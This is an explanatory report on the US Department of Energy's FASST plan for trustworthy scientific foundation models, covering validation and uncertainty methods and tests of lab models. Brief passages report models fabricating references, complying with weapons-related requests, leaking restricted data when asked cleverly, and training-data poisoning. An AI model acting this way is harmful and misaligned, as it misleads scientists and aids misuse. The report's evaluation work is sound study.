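# Safe, secure and trustworthy foundation models for science at US Department of Energy laboratories

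## What did the Department of Energy propose, and what did it mean by "trustworthy"?

In 2024 the US Department of Energy (DOE) proposed building large AI models for science, in an initiative called Frontiers in AI for Science, Security and Technology (FASST). DOE owns 17 national laboratories, including Argonne, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, and planned to use their particle accelerators, X-ray sources and supercomputers, several of which are among the world's fastest, along with the data these machines produce. Laboratory staff study physics, chemistry, materials, climate and energy, and some look after the country's nuclear weapons under the National Nuclear Security Administration, an agency within DOE. One of FASST's four pillars was titled "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI Models and Systems".

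### What a foundation model is

DOE's proposal concerned foundation models, which *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security* (Carter, Feddema and colleagues, 2023) describes as models that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks. Training usually has two stages. In the first and longer stage, developers give a neural network an enormous amount of data with pieces hidden, such as a word in a sentence. A program adjusts the network's parameters (its internal numbers, often hundreds of billions of them) until the network predicts the hidden pieces well. Nobody has to label the data by hand, because the hidden piece is the right answer. In the second stage, called fine-tuning, developers train the same network a little further for one purpose, such as answering questions about batteries. They measure training data in tokens, which are words,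 fragments of words or similarly small units of other data.

Scientists had used machine learning for years before this, but they mostly built one model per problem. Carter and colleagues give an early example of the change. In 2020, researchers at Waseda University in Japan pooled 14 data sources from 10 materials projects and trained a single network to predict more than 40 parameters. Very large models also sometimes show emergent behaviour, meaning abilities that their builders did not plan. But if hundreds of applications rely on one model, a flaw in it passes into all of them.

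In 2023, it was unclear whether the method would work in science. Guessing missing words teaches a network a good deal about how language works. Carter and colleagues thought researchers still had to invent tasks that would teach a network as much about a material or a moving fluid, and they said the abilities they hoped for were unproven outside text and ordinary images.

### How FASST came about

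The plan grew out of workshops that the laboratories held in 2019 and 2022. *AI for Science, Energy and Security*, by the laboratory leaders Stevens, Carter and colleagues, reports that more than 1,300 researchers took part in the two rounds. The 2019 participants discussed possible applications field by field. Language models had changed AI by 2022, and the organisers arranged that year's discussion around six general approaches, including foundation models. Carter and colleagues wrote up the 2022 round in May 2023. They proposed that DOE build a "digital" subject expert for each of its main fields, using all the simulation output, experimental records, computer codes and published literature it held on that field. They also expected such models to need "extensive and rigorous evaluation suites", well beyond what ordinary simulations require.

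The pillar's three adjectives match the title of an executive order that President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order gave DOE two different jobs (Federal Register, 2023). DOE had 270 days to plan tools to test whether an AI model could produce nuclear, biological, chemical or other threats, and it was to develop guardrails against them. It also had 180 days to develop tools for building foundation models useful to basic and applied science, and to seek partners who would build such models on its computers. FASST took on both jobs. The phrase was already the pillar's name when a later order revoked Biden's on 20 January 2025, according to the notes to the US Code on CustomsMobile.

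Deputy Energy Secretary David Turk announced FASST on 7 May 2024 at an AI exhibition in Washington. He asked the audience to imagine a model like ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry", according to Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative* (2024). DOE published its roadmap on 16 July. The U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four pillars: data, computing, models and applications. DOE would put the laboratories' data into a form fit for training and build more energy-efficient AI supercomputers. Researchers, including the laboratories' 40,000 scientists, would then develop "trustworthy foundation AI models" and apply them to batteries, the power grid and fusion.

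In a handout the same month, DOE promised for the models pillar to build and validate models for science in the same class as the most advanced ones anywhere, and to learn from building them how to predict and manage emergent behaviour. Axios had already reported in May that DOE wanted to develop foundation models partly to find out whether there are markers of trustworthiness, and what they are. DOE therefore began without a finished definition of a trustworthy model and planned to find one as part of the work.

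### Seven goals on one slide

The closest thing to a definition comes from Rick Stevens, an associate director of Argonne and a member of the committee behind the 2023 report. His slides for a briefing on 29 May, *Frontier AI for Science Security and Technology* (Stevens, 2024), include a page headed "Trustworthy and Responsible AI" that lists seven goals. DOE had not adopted these goals as a standard. The page is among the backup slides on risk, and the agenda of the Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee (2024), which heard the talk, lists the talk as a 45-minute "update" at the end of the afternoon. The only vote on the agenda concerned a different report. Stevens gave no thresholds, tests or examples for the goals, but the laboratories' work provides many examples.

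The list opens with alignment with human values and operational constraints. In 2023, the laboratory leaders had named the safe control of a fusion reactor as one use of AI. Such a reactor holds a very hot gas in place long enough for its atoms to fuse. A controller that learns only to prolong the burn may push the magnets or the walls beyond what they can withstand, so it also has to learn to stay within the operators' limits.

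Models should also comply with the known laws of physics and logic "when required". This matters most for surrogates, which are fast imitations of slow simulations. Carter and colleagues describe a fusion surrogate that runs more than 5,000 times faster than the original code, and they hoped to speed up climate models at least a thousandfold. A conventional climate code solves equations for the conservation of energy and mass, but a surrogate trained only to match its output can predict heat that has no source, unless its builders add conservation as a constraint.

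The next requirement is reproducible behaviour and results. Chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, so the same question can bring different answers. Carter and colleagues wanted a language model that could extract every recorded property of a material from millions of documents. If two runs produced different tables, researchers could not safely rely on either.

Stevens used "robustness" to mean that a model should cope with noise and with changes in its surroundings. Accelerators need this because their magnets and incoming beams drift, often in ways the operators do not know. A model tuned to how the machine behaved last month will steer it badly today. Carter and colleagues report promising first results from methods that compensate for such drift automatically.

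Stevens also asked for models that respect privacy and resist attempts to make them reveal restricted information. A model trained on classified weapons documents may reproduce passages from them if someone words a request cleverly enough. The cancer-treatment model that Carter and colleagues sketched may reveal patient records in the same way.

PermitAI, which DOE has released since 2024, is a concrete example of where compliance with regulation and policy matters. The tool is meant to improve the speed and quality of federal environmental permitting. It appears in the U.S. Department of Energy's *What is Super Intelligence?*, a page that uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI. If such a tool left out a legally required step, the permit could be challenged, even if the rest of the document was well written.

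The last item on the list is that models should explain their reasoning and justify their conclusions. When a weapon component fails, laboratory staff write a "significant findings" report and then spend person-months searching design, manufacturing and test records for the root cause. Carter and colleagues proposed using language models for much of this search. But an engineer cannot act on a conclusion about a nuclear weapon without seeing which records support it and how.

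These goals can conflict. In the weapons case, a full justification would cite documents that some readers have no clearance to see, so a better explanation may reveal more restricted information. None of the seven goals requires a model to be accurate or to state how far off it may be, although Carter and colleagues had included validation and uncertainty quantification (estimating the likely error of a prediction) in every model-building campaign they proposed.

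Below the goals Stevens put four open questions:

- How can one systematically compare the behaviour of different models?
- How can one comprehensively assess what a model knows about a field?
- How can one assess emergent behaviour, or new capabilities in science?
- How can one assess a model's ability to synthesise scientific knowledge?

All four are about measurement. So three weeks after the launch, one of the initiative's main planners had a list of desirable properties but no settled way to tell whether a model had them.

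Others at the laboratories defined these terms differently. Argonne National Laboratory's *AI for Science, Energy, and Security Report 2023* (2023) uses "Responsible AI" to cover explainability, validation, security and privacy, as well as ethics and the effect on jobs. Prasanna Balaprakash, director of AI programmes at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, called for systems that are "safe, robust, transparent, trustworthy and energy efficient", listing trustworthiness alongside safety and robustness rather than using it as the name for all of them.

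### Three meanings in one title

"Safe, secure, and trustworthy" covers at least three demands, and each needs its own kind of test. A scientist using a model in good faith could be misled by its mistakes, and so wants to know whether its answers are right and its error estimates are accurate. A security official wants to know whether the model would help someone build a weapon, which it could do by answering correctly. Whoever runs the computers has to protect the training data and the model's weights (roughly, its parameters) from thieves and saboteurs.

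The National Academies' *Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery and Innovation* (2025), a study of how DOE should use foundation models, treats reliability and security separately. It discusses reliability together with the checks that laboratories make on simulations. Under security, it distinguishes attacks on a model, such as stealing it or poisoning its training data, from the use of a model as a weapon, for instance to write malicious code.

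A model can easily pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a laboratory's protein-design model might make excellent predictions and give reliable error estimates. But as it improves, it becomes more useful both to drug chemists and to anyone who wants to make a toxin, so greater accuracy makes the problem of misuse worse. Carter and colleagues warned that foundation models for biomedicine and security could spread harm, and they wanted government agencies to develop them jointly.

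A model can also be made safer without becoming more accurate. OpenAI trained GPT-4, its leading model in 2023, to refuse requests for help with weapons, but this training did not improve its physics. Researchers who tried it in materials chemistry, physics and quantum information found it "knowledgeable, frequently wrong, and interesting to talk to", a description Stevens quoted on his slides.

Security measures settle neither matter. A model on a closed classified network can still be wrong, and an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may download, can be accurate. Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies told Axios that a frontier model trained on classified data could give an adversary "a single point of attack" for extracting that data. Security and correctness do overlap in the training data, where a breach can lead to scientific errors. Carter and colleagues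 noted that bad data, added on purpose or by accident, can undermine the correctness of the finished model.

The U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) now follows the division more closely than it did in the pillar's title. It lists adversarial testing against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, privacy-enhancing technology, and the assessment of models' scientific abilities as separate activities.

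### The planned scale, and the case for building

Stevens's slides also show the planned scale of the effort. He sketched eleven models matched to DOE's missions, in fields such as materials and chemistry, biology, nuclear security, particle physics and the power grid. A "knowledge integration" model would read the literature, interact with human users and manage exchanges among the others. His targets for each US fiscal year rise steeply. Computing power is given in AI exaflops, each a billion billion low-precision operations per second.

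| Fiscal year | Domain models | Applications | Computing (AI exaflops) | Active users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 3 | 10 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 2027 | 6 | 20 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 2028 | 8 | 30 | 200 | 5,000 |
| 2029 | 10 | 40 | 500 | 10,000 |
| 2030 | 12 | 60 | 1,000 | 20,000 |

The work would take about 2,000 full-time staff. Stevens tentatively planned for 1,000 trillion tokens of training data over five years, compared with roughly 15 trillion each for GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3. Accelerators, fusion, cosmology, reactors and manufacturing would each supply 100 trillion tokens, while computer science would supply only 3 trillion. He warned that delays in preparing the data would hold up everything else.

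These were planning figures and are not always consistent (another slide lists 100 applications, while the table ends at 60). They were also much more ambitious than the workshop report from a year earlier. Carter and colleagues had expected prototypes of up to about a billion parameters within three years. They expected the first large models with the breadth of a subject expert only within ten years, whereas Stevens wanted a dozen mature ones within six.

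Companies were already spending far more on such models, but Helena Fu, who directed DOE's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, told Axios that FASST would take on problems, including national security, in which the private sector "won't be investing" or cannot invest. Carter and colleagues argued that companies follow the market, and that their data differ in kind from the output of a fusion experiment or a weapons simulation. DOE had both the data and the computers. Carter and colleagues estimated that by late 2023 its two newest supercomputers would have nearly five times the capacity of the system on which OpenAI trained GPT-4. But those machines were also needed for other work, and in 2024 Stevens put the need at ten times DOE's existing capacity for AI.

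Stevens also argued that to regulate AI, the government needs people who understand the technology and its risks but do not work for the industry being regulated, and that DOE could be that neutral party. This is a good argument for having experts inside government, but a weaker one for building a dozen new models, because people can also learn a great deal by testing models that others have built.

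The National Academies committee took the objection about money seriously but still favored building models. It thought private interests would not meet the government's needs, and that public and private efforts would complement each other. Inside the laboratories, the balance was already shifting toward commercial models. In January 2025, Hoisie (2025) showed colleagues at Brookhaven National Laboratory the same eleven models in *FASST & Related AI Initiatives*, but added a "FASST 2.0 concept". Under this concept, DOE's scientists would get first-class access to the leading models, and DOE would test commercial AI on the department's hardest problems, partly to decide where to invest.

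## How do the laboratories decide whether a computed prediction can be relied on?

Long before FASST, the three weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia) had to decide how much to trust computer predictions that they could not test directly. The methods they developed are DOE's strictest, but they are poorly suited to foundation models.

### The end of nuclear testing

At the height of the Cold War, the United States exploded about one nuclear warhead a week in the Nevada desert. *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* (Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl, 2016) calls these tests "final exams" for both the warheads and the scientists. President George H. W. Bush signed a nine-month moratorium in 1992, Bill Clinton extended it, and the country has not exploded a nuclear weapon since. In 2025 President Donald Trump ordered testing to start "on an equal basis" with other countries,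 but *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) found that later statements by senior officials did not clarify whether this meant explosions.

Weapons designers had always used computer codes, but they had relied on nuclear tests to correct them. According to Zimmerman and Dorn (2002), the older codes contained poorly understood parameters that often had to be adjusted to make calculations match test results. This works well enough if the next warhead resembles the last one, but it helps little with questions the tests never covered, such as how a bomb will behave once its plutonium is fifty years old.

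Victor Reis, who then ran DOE's defence programmes, led a team from the three laboratories that proposed a different basis for confidence. Scientists would model the physics of a nuclear explosion in detail and check the models against experiments that stop short of one. In 1993 the planners estimated that they had ten years to make computers 10,000 times faster than the best then available, partly because the last people with experience of underground tests were about to retire.

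In 1999 Brent Scowcroft, Henry Kissinger and John Deutch wrote to the Senate that the scientific case for maintaining the nuclear stockpile without tests "simply has not been made". Reis and colleagues accept that such doubts were arguably justified at the time, and they give an example of how good codes can mislead. When Livermore planned its laser, the National Ignition Facility, the best codes indicated that it could ignite a fusion reaction. Attempts failed for years, partly because small flaws distorted the fuel capsule far more than physicists had first thought. Even a plastic support membrane 110 nanometres thick could distort it this way. The laser did not achieve ignition until December 2022.

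### Verification, validation and uncertainty

After nuclear test explosions ended, checking the simulation codes became a separate job. By fiscal year 2001 the weapons computing programme had a separate element for verification and validation, and by 2007 Sandia had a department for validation and uncertainty quantification. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published standards on the subject in 2006 and 2009.

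Verification means checking that a computer code solves its equations correctly. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) describes a common way to do this. An engineer picks a formula, works out which problem it solves, and has the code solve that problem on finer and finer grids, checking how quickly the error shrinks. If halving the grid spacing should in theory cut the error to a quarter but only cuts it in half, either the code has a bug or the grid is still too coarse. For real problems, where the exact answer is unknown, engineers estimate the remaining numerical error by comparing results from successive grids.

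Validation means checking by experiment that a model represents the real world well enough for its intended use. A code may solve its equations correctly and still fail this check because the equations leave out friction, for example. The experiment must not be one used to tune the model, since a model adjusted to fit a measurement will naturally agree with it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls such tuning "calibration" and distinguishes it from validation.

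Uncertainty quantification means estimating how wrong a prediction may be and why. Some of the uncertainty, called aleatory, is real variation that further study cannot remove, such as small differences between manufactured parts. The rest, called epistemic, comes from gaps in knowledge, such as a badly measured material property or a missing piece of physics, and shrinks as people learn more.

### One comparison, worked through

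Suppose a simulation predicts that a component will heat up by 102 degrees, and in the experiment it heats up by 98. Engineers call the simulation result S and the measured result D, and the gap between them is the comparison error:

E = S − D = 102 − 98 = 4

The next step is to ask how large a gap could arise even if the model were perfect. Say the standard uncertainty is 1 degree for the numerical solution, 2 for the inputs (such as the power of the heater) and 2 for the measurement. If these errors are independent, they will partly cancel, so engineers add their squares and take the root:

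u = √(1² + 2² + 2²) = √9 = 3

The best estimate of the model's own error is therefore 4 degrees, with a standard uncertainty of 3 degrees. Allowing two standard uncertainties on each side, which covers about 95% of cases if the errors follow a bell curve, gives a range from −2 to 10 degrees. That range includes zero, so the experiment has not shown whether the model is right or wrong, only that an error much above 10 degrees is unlikely. This is good enough if the component can withstand a rise of 150 degrees, but the engineers need a better experiment if it fails at 105.

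A poor experiment can make a model look good. If the thermometer were uncertain by 10 degrees, u would rise to about 10, and the same gap of 4 would look like excellent agreement.

A validation result holds for only one quantity under one set of conditions. ASME's *Verification and Validation in Computations* describes its standards as measuring accuracy for specified variables at specified validation points. Using the model elsewhere requires engineers to interpolate between those points or extrapolate beyond them. ASME's teaching module *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025) gives the example of a traffic model, which planners should check against data from rush hour rather than a quiet Sunday morning.

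### Margins and maturity scores

In a weapon, the size of an error matters less than whether it could cause a failure. The laboratories began using a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties in 2001, and by 2006 NNSA had made it the main way to certify the stockpile, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons*, a report by Congress's audit office. Engineers list the steps a weapon must complete to work. For each step, they estimate how far it is from failing (the margin, M) and the uncertainty in that margin (U).

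A National Academies committee that evaluated the method for Congress in 2009 illustrated it with a detonator. The detonator needs 100 volts to fire, give or take 5, and the firing system supplies 150 volts, give or take 10. The margin (M) is 50 volts and the total uncertainty (U) is 15 volts, so M/U is about 3.3. A ratio well above 1 is grounds for confidence, while a ratio close to 1 needs careful examination.

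The committee added the two uncertainties. Adding their squares instead, as in the heating example, would give U ≈ 11 and a ratio of about 4.5 for the same detonator. The ratio therefore means little unless the laboratory also states how it combined the uncertainties.

Detonators are easy to test, but most of the nuclear steps are harder to test, and few of the old underground tests took place near the point of failure. The codes therefore have to supply much of both the margin and the uncertainty. The 2009 committee judged the method sound and valuable but found the list of critical steps incomplete. A senior manager at Sandia told the committee that uncertainty quantification was still a goal and not yet a reality. The method has remained in use, and JASON (2026), a group of scientists who advise the government, describes margins and uncertainties as essential to the yearly certification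 of the weapons.

A ratio also doesn't show how carefully someone worked it out. *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation* (Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano, 2007) proposed a scorecard for this at Sandia. Assessors score a simulation project from 0 to 3 on each of six elements.

| Element | What assessors examine | What level 3 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Representation and geometry | Simplifications in the shape of the system | Parts modelled "as built", including gaps and fasteners |
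| Physics and materials | How far the models rest on physics and how much on fitting | Physics-based models throughout, with minimal calibration |
| Code verification | Software errors and faulty algorithms | Rigorous tests of all important algorithms and features |
| Solution verification | Numerical and human errors in the results | Small numerical errors; independent repeats of important runs |
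| Model validation | Agreement with experiments | Known accuracy for all important outputs, in conditions directly relevant to the use |
| Uncertainty and sensitivity | How thoroughly analysts traced the uncertainties | Full treatment of both kinds of uncertainty, with no significant assumptions |

At level 0, a project relies on personal judgement, which the three researchers thought acceptable for an early study with little at stake. At level 3, independent reviewers have checked nearly everything, which is appropriate for a decision to certify a weapon based mainly on simulation. The researchers "flatly reject" the idea that more detailed physics alone makes one simulation more predictive than another.

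They also warn that the scores measure the maturity of the work, not the accuracy of the prediction. In their example, analysts who had ignored uncertainty run a set of simulations and find that the strength of welded joints varies enough to matter. This raises the project's uncertainty score from 0 to 1. The predictions are no more accurate, but the decision-maker now knows about the variation in weld strength.

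### Where the steps fail for a foundation model

In 2025 the National Academies committee on foundation models concluded that these methods do not apply directly to such models and that no equivalent methods exist for them. Verification is the first difficulty, because an airflow code approximates the correct solution to a set of equations, but no equation defines the correct next word of a sentence. Engineers can verify the software that trains a language model to predict hidden words, but even if that software has no errors, the model may still write false statements.

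A surrogate is easier to check, because its builders can compare it with the slow simulation it imitates. But Jakeman and colleagues point out that theory seldom predicts how fast a neural network's error should fall as the network or its training data grow. The error often levels off because training has settled on a mediocre solution, so an error that stops falling is much weaker evidence of a bug than it would be in conventional code. They suggest training the network several times, with different random starting values and different samples of data, and reporting how much the error varies. For a large foundation model, each training run could take weeks on a supercomputer.

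Published results may be a poor test of a company's language model, because the model may have been trained on the article that reports the experiment. A correct answer may then be recall rather than prediction. Companies rarely publish their training data, so a laboratory often cannot check, whereas the builders of a surrogate know what they trained it on. New measurements avoid the problem, and the 2025 committee expects AI for science to need "more and different physical experiments".

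Such experiments can be elaborate. To validate conventional models for detecting muffled nuclear tests, NNSA set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel on 30 September and recorded the explosions with seismometers, chemical samplers and several other kinds of sensor (NNSA, 2026). The data cannot have been used to train any model completed before that day. But a laboratory could not afford to run an experiment on this scale for every question its staff might ask a chatbot.

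Validation also presupposes a fixed intended use, which a general model lacks. The committee's example is a model applied to coolant flow in a reactor and then, with minimal retraining, to mapping risks across a region. Success at one task is poor evidence of success at the other. A laboratory can validate the model separately for each use, as it would a simulation code, but it then loses part of the saving that made a single general model attractive.

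Free text causes a more basic problem, because E = S − D needs two numbers. If a model's output is that a weld "will probably crack under repeated heating", there is no number for S. Somebody has to judge whether the answer is right, and two experts may disagree if it is only partly right. It helps to require a numerical answer, or to have the model run a verified simulation code and report the result. *Machine Learning to Foundation Models* (2026), a review of AI for designing tiny optical structures, recommends using such tools and marking which results are unverified predictions and which have been validated by a solver or an experiment.

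The last difficulty is extrapolation, because any model becomes less reliable outside the conditions in which people have checked it. For weapons codes, the 2009 committee thought the laboratories could, in principle, certify a new warhead without a nuclear test if the design was close enough to tested ones, and it urged them to look for ways to quantify "closeness". It is much harder to measure how close a question is to a training set of several trillion words. A network may also break physical laws that are built into a conventional code when a question is far from its training data, and its answers may still be just as fluent. The 2025 committee warned that narrow error ranges can hide the risk of failure, for instance where rare but critical events hardly appear in the training data.

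### Ensembles and conformal prediction

One way statisticians partly make up for the missing error estimates is to train an ensemble, a set of similar networks that differ in their random starting values or in the data they learn from. If five networks put a material's melting point between 998 and 1,002 degrees, their agreement suggests that the data determine the answer closely. If they range from 700 to 1,300, a researcher has reason to distrust the average. But networks with the same gaps in their data can all be wrong in the same way, which makes their agreement misleading. Training five copies of a very large model is also expensive. The 2025 committee thought that ensembles were useful but did not fully meet DOE's needs.

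Split conformal prediction works with a single network and requires no assumption about how the errors are distributed. The user sets aside some cases with known answers, keeps them out of training, and records the size of the network's error on each. Suppose there are 99 calibration cases and the user wants a range that contains the true value 90% of the time. The user sorts the errors from smallest to largest and takes the 90th. If that error is 6 degrees, the range for every new prediction extends 6 degrees above and below it.

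The reason this works is a matter of counting. The new case brings the total to 100 errors. If the new case is the same sort of case as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any place in the order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. In general, with n calibration cases and an accepted failure rate α, the user takes the error at position k, rounded up to a whole number, and calls it q:

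k = (n + 1)(1 − α)

Probability that the true value lies within q of the prediction ≥ 1 − α

In the example, n = 99 and α = 0.1, so k = 100 × 0.9 = 90. The guarantee holds however inaccurate the network is, because an inaccurate network gets a wide range.

Conformal prediction's guarantee is an average over cases. If one alloy in ten is of a rare type, a model's error ranges could contain the true value for 90% of alloys overall, but for 95% of the common ones and only 45% of the rare ones. The guarantee also depends on new cases resembling the calibration cases. A laboratory that calibrates a model on steel at room temperature and then uses it inside a reactor no longer has any guarantee, and the calculation will not show this. The method gives valid error ranges for interpolation but does not solve the problem of extrapolation. To apply it to free text, the user must first find a way to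 score an answer as a number.

### What the 2025 proposals ask for, and what they would cost

Jakeman, of Sandia, and colleagues make 16 recommendations for neural networks that predict physical systems. They advise researchers to state a model's purpose and the conditions for its use before building it, verify it on simple problems and then on realistic ones, validate it on independent data, and estimate every source of uncertainty. The remaining recommendations concern record-keeping, software tests, explanation and fair comparison. On fair comparison, they cite McGreivy and Hakim, who reviewed 76 papers on machine learning for fluid equations and found that 79% had claimed to beat standard methods by comparing against weak versions of them.

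The paper's example is the Humboldt Glacier in Greenland. Researchers train a network on simulations of the ice and calibrate it with measurements of how fast the surface moves. They then check whether it predicts how quickly the glacier's grounding line, where the ice begins to float, has shifted over the past decade. They use it to forecast ice loss by 2100 only after this validation. At each stage the physics becomes more complex and the data scarcer, and there are no data for 2100. According to the paper, reliable ways to estimate the error in such a forecast from a purely learned model still need a good deal of research.

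The National Academies committee recommended that DOE lead the development of verification, validation and uncertainty methods for foundation models, give high priority to collecting data for them, and enforce common rules for training, documenting and reproducing models. It also wanted DOE to prioritize hybrids that combine foundation models with conventional codes, which would keep some of the physics under established checks.

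The committee suggested stricter tests for uses that carry more risk. For exploratory science, it suggested checking that results are reproducible and physically consistent. A model that supports a regulatory decision would also need full records of its data and training, and validated error estimates. One that controls equipment in real time would have to respond within fixed time limits and fail safely. Before taking control, it would run against a simulator, then on the real control hardware, and then in "shadow mode", in which staff log its outputs but do not act on them. Any change to the model, its data or its operating conditions would mean qualifying it again.

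One objection to this last rule is that such standards are too demanding for models that change so fast. Companies replace their leading models within months, so a laboratory might finish qualifying one version just as its supplier withdraws it. Jakeman and colleagues admit that their demands for documentation "may seem burdensome", but argue that the effort makes others more willing to adopt a method. The committee acknowledges that retraining and revalidating large models uses a great deal of energy and computing time.

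The objection is strongest for low-risk work, where the committee asked for little. A chemist who uses a model to suggest compounds will find out in the laboratory which suggestions were bad. For high-risk work, staff can freeze one version of a model and keep it for years, as they might a simulation code, if they hold the weights themselves. That favours open-weight and in-house models over those that run on a company's servers. The committee considered foundation models suitable now for exploration, surrogate modelling and advice, but wanted DOE to have its own standards before using them for control, protection or licensing.

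## What models have the laboratories built, and how did they test them?

Argonne has built a language model, AuroraGPT, to assist researchers. Oak Ridge has built HydraGNN, a network that predicts the energy of a material and the forces on its atoms. The two models need different tests because AuroraGPT produces text and HydraGNN produces numbers.

### AuroraGPT

Argonne funds AuroraGPT, named after its Aurora supercomputer, from internal research funds. Rick Stevens leads the project. Its long-term goal, according to *AuroraGPT* (Thakur, 2025), is a model that can work with many kinds of scientific data, reason about causes and produce new insights. The project's web page (Argonne National Laboratory, *AuroraGPT*) describes it as a pilot for the general scientific models that DOE envisioned for FASST. Eight groups divide the work: planning, data, pre-training, evaluation, post-training (fine-tuning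 the model to follow instructions), inference (running it for users), distribution and communication.

The data group set out to combine ordinary web text with about 100 million scientific papers. Many papers exist only as PDFs, and the programs that extract text from them vary widely in accuracy and in how much computing they need, so the group wrote software that estimates each document's complexity and picks a suitable program. The group also removes duplicates, because models tend to memorise text that recurs in their training data. Databases of genes and chemical compounds caused a similar problem, because putting each record into a fixed template produced thousands of nearly identical passages. The group instead had a language model write a short narrative about each record. The model tended to ignore some fields unless it was explicitly instructed to consider them all.

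Argonne used Aurora to train AuroraGPT-7B-2T, which has 7 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens. The project page lists planned sizes from 8 billion to 400 billion parameters or more, but Thakur's slides from September 2025 still listed no trained AuroraGPT model larger than 7 billion. Argonne's in-house service offered four versions of AuroraGPT alongside more than 20 open-weight models, most of them from companies. One of these, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, is nearly 60 times as large as AuroraGPT-7B-2T.

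### How Argonne tests a research assistant

The project's evaluation work is further along than its model building. Franck Cappello leads the evaluation group with Sandeep Madireddy and Bo Li. According to Argonne National Laboratory's *Evaluation and Safety*, there was no established method for measuring a model's scientific skills. Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues (2025) proposed four kinds of test in *EAIRA* and tried them mainly on company models.

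Multiple-choice questions take the least effort to use, because a program can mark them. For astronomy, the researchers had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro write five questions on each of 885 review articles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 85% correctly, GPT-4o 80% and Gemini itself 78%. Such tests quickly become outdated. *Language Model Evaluation and Safety for Scientific Tasks* (Madireddy, 2025) already lists this one as probably saturated, meaning that the best models score too high for the test to distinguish between them.

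The group then brought in 140 researchers to help produce harder questions in five fields. People wrote 720 questions and language models wrote 260. Reviewers assessed only 317 of these 980 questions and accepted 254, or four-fifths of those they assessed. The total was low mainly because there were too few reviewers, though Cappello and colleagues take it as a sign of how hard it is to write good questions. When several people reviewed the same question, they agreed on whether to accept it only 61% of the time. Meta's Llama 3 70B answered 26% of the accepted questions correctly, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among five options. This low score could mean that the questions are very hard, or that many are faulty or ambiguous.

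Open-ended questions test more than recall, but marking them takes more work. Code is the easiest to mark because a program can test it. The SciCode test has 80 research problems divided into 338 steps, and a model solves a problem only if its code works at every step and as a whole. OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the strongest models of the time, solved 7.7% of the problems. For questions on atomic layer deposition, a way of growing very thin films, seven experts marked GPT-4o's answers by hand. They rated the answers' quality 3.7 out of 5 on average and found at least five fabrications. Harder questions tended to get worse answers.

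In a laboratory-style experiment, an expert takes a real research problem, gives several models the same prompts and grades their answers from A to F, where A is the standard of a human researcher. One expert wanted a way to save the state of a large model during training without delaying it. Researchers had published a solution a few months earlier, and the experiment tested whether the models could work it out. Perplexity Pro, which searches the web, earned an A for its literature search by finding the paper, so its high grades on the later steps are weak evidence that it could have solved the problem unaided. Claude 3 and Llama 3 405B each got an F for inventing references.

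The group also uses these experiments to track progress. GPT-4o needed five prompts to reach the key insight and o1-preview needed one. However, Argonne had given o1-preview extra science-oriented instructions, which makes the comparison less reliable. The method is slow, since two researchers spent five or six hours on each task.

The last method is to record what scientists ask a model in their own work. In November 2024, Argonne staff held 180 conversations with o1-preview about problems they brought. Half of them rated its solutions strong or exceptional, but only 21% found them notably novel. These are the impressions of volunteers, so the group also had Llama 3.3 score 125 transcripts on 29 scientific skills. It scored o1-preview high on knowledge and clear writing, and low on evaluating evidence critically and designing experiments. Cappello and colleagues call this scoring a proof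 of concept that needs human checking, because model judges tend to give higher scores than people do.

On 28 February 2025, about 1,500 scientists at nine laboratories did the same with newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They brought more than 2,800 problems and assessed over 15,000 answers. A judge model also scored the answers, and Madireddy reports that the results held up when the group replaced GPT-4o with o1 as judge. But both judges come from OpenAI, so they may miss the same errors.

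### Science models against general ones

*SciTrust 2.0* (Herron, Yin and Wang, 2025), from Oak Ridge, compared four language models trained for science with three general-purpose models from companies. It divided trustworthiness into four dimensions. Truthfulness covers correct facts, sound logic and the absence of fabrication. Adversarial robustness means that a model still answers correctly when someone misspells or rewords the question. Scientific safety concerns hazardous knowledge and harmful requests. For scientific ethics, the models judged whether described research was ethical, in eight areas such as animal testing and data privacy.

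A program marked the multiple-choice questions. For the open-ended science questions, GPT-4o used review articles to write about 500 question-and-answer pairs in each of four fields, then criticised and rewrote them. Scientists rated small samples and preferred the rewritten versions. Software compared each model's answer with the reference answer by shared words and by meaning, and GPT-4o also graded the models' answers.

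The table gives some of the results. The logic column shows the better of each model's two scores, with and without worked examples in the prompt. The last column shows how often requests for help with chemical or biological weapons or drugs succeeded.

| Model | Parameters | Logic questions correct | Chemistry answers: GPT-4o's grade (0–1) | Chemistry answers: word overlap (0–1) | Harmful requests that succeeded |
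|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *General* | | | | | |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | Not published | 94% | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (Anthropic) | Not published | 94% | 0.78 | 0.42 | 4% |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 109 billion | 83% | 0.64 | 0.44 | 14% |
| *Science* | | | | | |
| FORGE-L (Oak Ridge) | 25.6 billion | 25% | 0.49 | 0.38 | 70% |
| SciGLM | 6 billion | 56% | 0.31 | 0.28 | 92% |
| Darwin 1.5 | 7 billion | 41% | 0.31 | 0.24 | 14% |
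| Galactica (Meta) | 120 billion | 37% | 0.30 | 0.24 | 56% |

Herron and colleagues conclude that the general models did better overall on every dimension. The gap was widest in logic and ethics. All three general models judged at least 96% of the ethical cases correctly in every area, while FORGE-L, when given no worked examples, did about as well as a coin toss.

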